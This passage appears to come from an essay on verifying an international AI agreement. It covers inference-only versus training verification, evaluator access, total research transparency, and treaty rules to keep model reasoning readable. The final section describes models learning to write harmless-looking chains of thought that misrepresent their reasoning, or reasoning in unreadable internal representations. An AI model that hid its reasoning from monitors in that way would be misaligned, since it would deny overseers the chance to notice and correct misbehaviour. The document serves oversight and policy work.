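### Inference first, training later

In *AI 2040*'s scenario, the United States and China make their agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The verification plan focuses first on showing that chips do only inference, and later on verified training. In the first stage, monitored chips would run approved models with approved inference code. Operators would remove the fast network between racks, wipe the racks' memory periodically, and record traffic so that a verifier could re-run samples of it.

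This order puts the easier work first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that inference-only verification could support a coordinated global pause on training. Training verification would allow some training within agreed restrictions, but is arguably more technically demanding. Starting with inference also helps prepare for training verification, because a verifier checking a limit on training still has to know that chips declared as serving users are not secretly training.

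Lui nevertheless warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification. Lui doesn't call it useless, say that researchers should stop working on it, or argue for going straight to training verification. A government could accept both Lui's advice and the order in *AI 2040* by funding the two kinds of work at the same time.

The rules under discussion in 2026 give a separate reason for such caution. A FLOP limit, a cap on research and a waiting period would all allow some training. If tools for checking permitted training are still years away when negotiations begin, governments may have to choose between stopping all training and agreeing to limits that they can't verify. Amodei's rejection of a pause suggests how hard it would be to persuade developers to accept a halt. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research uses two thirds of an unpaced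 company's computing. Much of that research involves training, so a halt would force the company to find other uses for many of its chips or leave them idle.

Equipment built for one rule can also be unsuited to the next. Slow links between small pods make it easier for a data centre's operator to show that nobody is training a large model there. If a later agreement permits monitored training, the operator will need fast links, along with training logs and somewhere to re-run the logged training.

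For governments that do want a halt, though, inference-only verification is the right tool. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Being able to keep running existing models might be what makes such a pause affordable. People who disagree about which technology to build first are therefore partly disagreeing about how much AI development should continue.

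### Whether the pressure reaches the model

Rules about computing give developers a reason to run computations that a verifier can account for and repeat, but not to build models whose weights people can interpret. Some rules and checking methods might also favour models with fixed weights, whole-number arithmetic or fewer active weights, but these features don't show why a model gave a particular answer.

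Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. Interpretability could then become valuable in negotiations, since a developer that understood its model could offer better evidence of its safety.

Access for evaluators is a more immediate proposal. Evaluators in Amodei's plan would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. This would reward companies that can give outsiders working accounts, test environments and understandable internal records, but it might not change the model at all.

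*AI 2040* would go much further. Its "total research transparency" would let everyone see roughly whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model architectures. Anyone could also run any experiment a researcher can. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that model weights would remain secure, even from the researchers, and customer data would stay private. Governments could look at one another's work, discuss anything that worried them, and perhaps agree to ban it.

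Cotra works at METR, which assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, and says this is difficult with less access. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to prepare questions that were obviously connected to that risk. It could not ask companies to describe their training process in detail, and they could redact what they shared. With total transparency, outsiders could notice problems they had not thought to ask about. Cotra thinks checking an agreed standard would then be almost trivial, even if the standard were somewhat vague.

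Under total transparency, companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects governments will most likely have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors. Total transparency, if adopted, would reduce the need for some inspectable designs. A state that publishes its training code has no use for a cryptographic proof that hides the code, though it would still need ways to protect weights and customer data.

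Scher and Thiergart also discuss designing AI systems to follow principles that states had agreed on, such as refusing to violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of the time, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A verifier would need tests good enough to find the situations in which a system ignored these principles.

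### Readable reasoning

Readable reasoning is probably the model feature with the strongest case for inclusion in a future treaty. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which has about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues that this text gives people a chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. On hard enough tasks, models with today's usual architecture need the text as working memory, so at least some of their reasoning has to pass through it.

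The paper also warns that this opportunity is fragile. If developers reward only correct answers, a model's reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. If they reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write harmless-looking text that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. New architectures might reason in internal numbers and write down little or nothing. The paper recommends that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when making training and release decisions. These recommendations are for developers, so making them treaty obligations would be a further step.

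A treaty could turn this aim into three different requirements, some much easier to check than others. The simplest would ban architectures that reason in unreadable internal numbers, sometimes called "neuralese". METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether they used such architectures, and Cotra reports that all four said no. A verifier could test these declarations, because the architecture determines how information passes from one step to the next. An inspector with the code, or a trusted computer re-running it, could check whether the model has an unreadable channel.

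States could also prohibit training that rewards a model for how its reasoning looks. Cotra notes that many companies intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' chains of thought, and that several have reported training on them by accident. A verifier would need the training log and the scoring program to check whether the program had read the reasoning or only the final answer. The parties would still have to agree on how much pressure is too much, and a log can't show every indirect effect of rewarding the answer.

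A requirement that the text truthfully reflect the model's reasoning would be the most useful and the hardest to check. Re-running the model reproduces the same text even if that text misrepresents the reasoning, so a verifier would need evidence about what happens inside the model. Interpretability research would then matter directly to compliance. Reading the text could also expose users' information and help a rival copy the model's abilities, so the parties might want a mutually approved program to read it.

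If the four companies' answers are true, a ban on unreadable architectures would not require any of them to give anything up. Parties to earlier arms-control treaties altered equipment most readily when the change was cheap. But if a developer found that models reason much better in internal numbers, the ban would require every party to forgo a large improvement, and each would have more reason to suspect the others of using it in secret.
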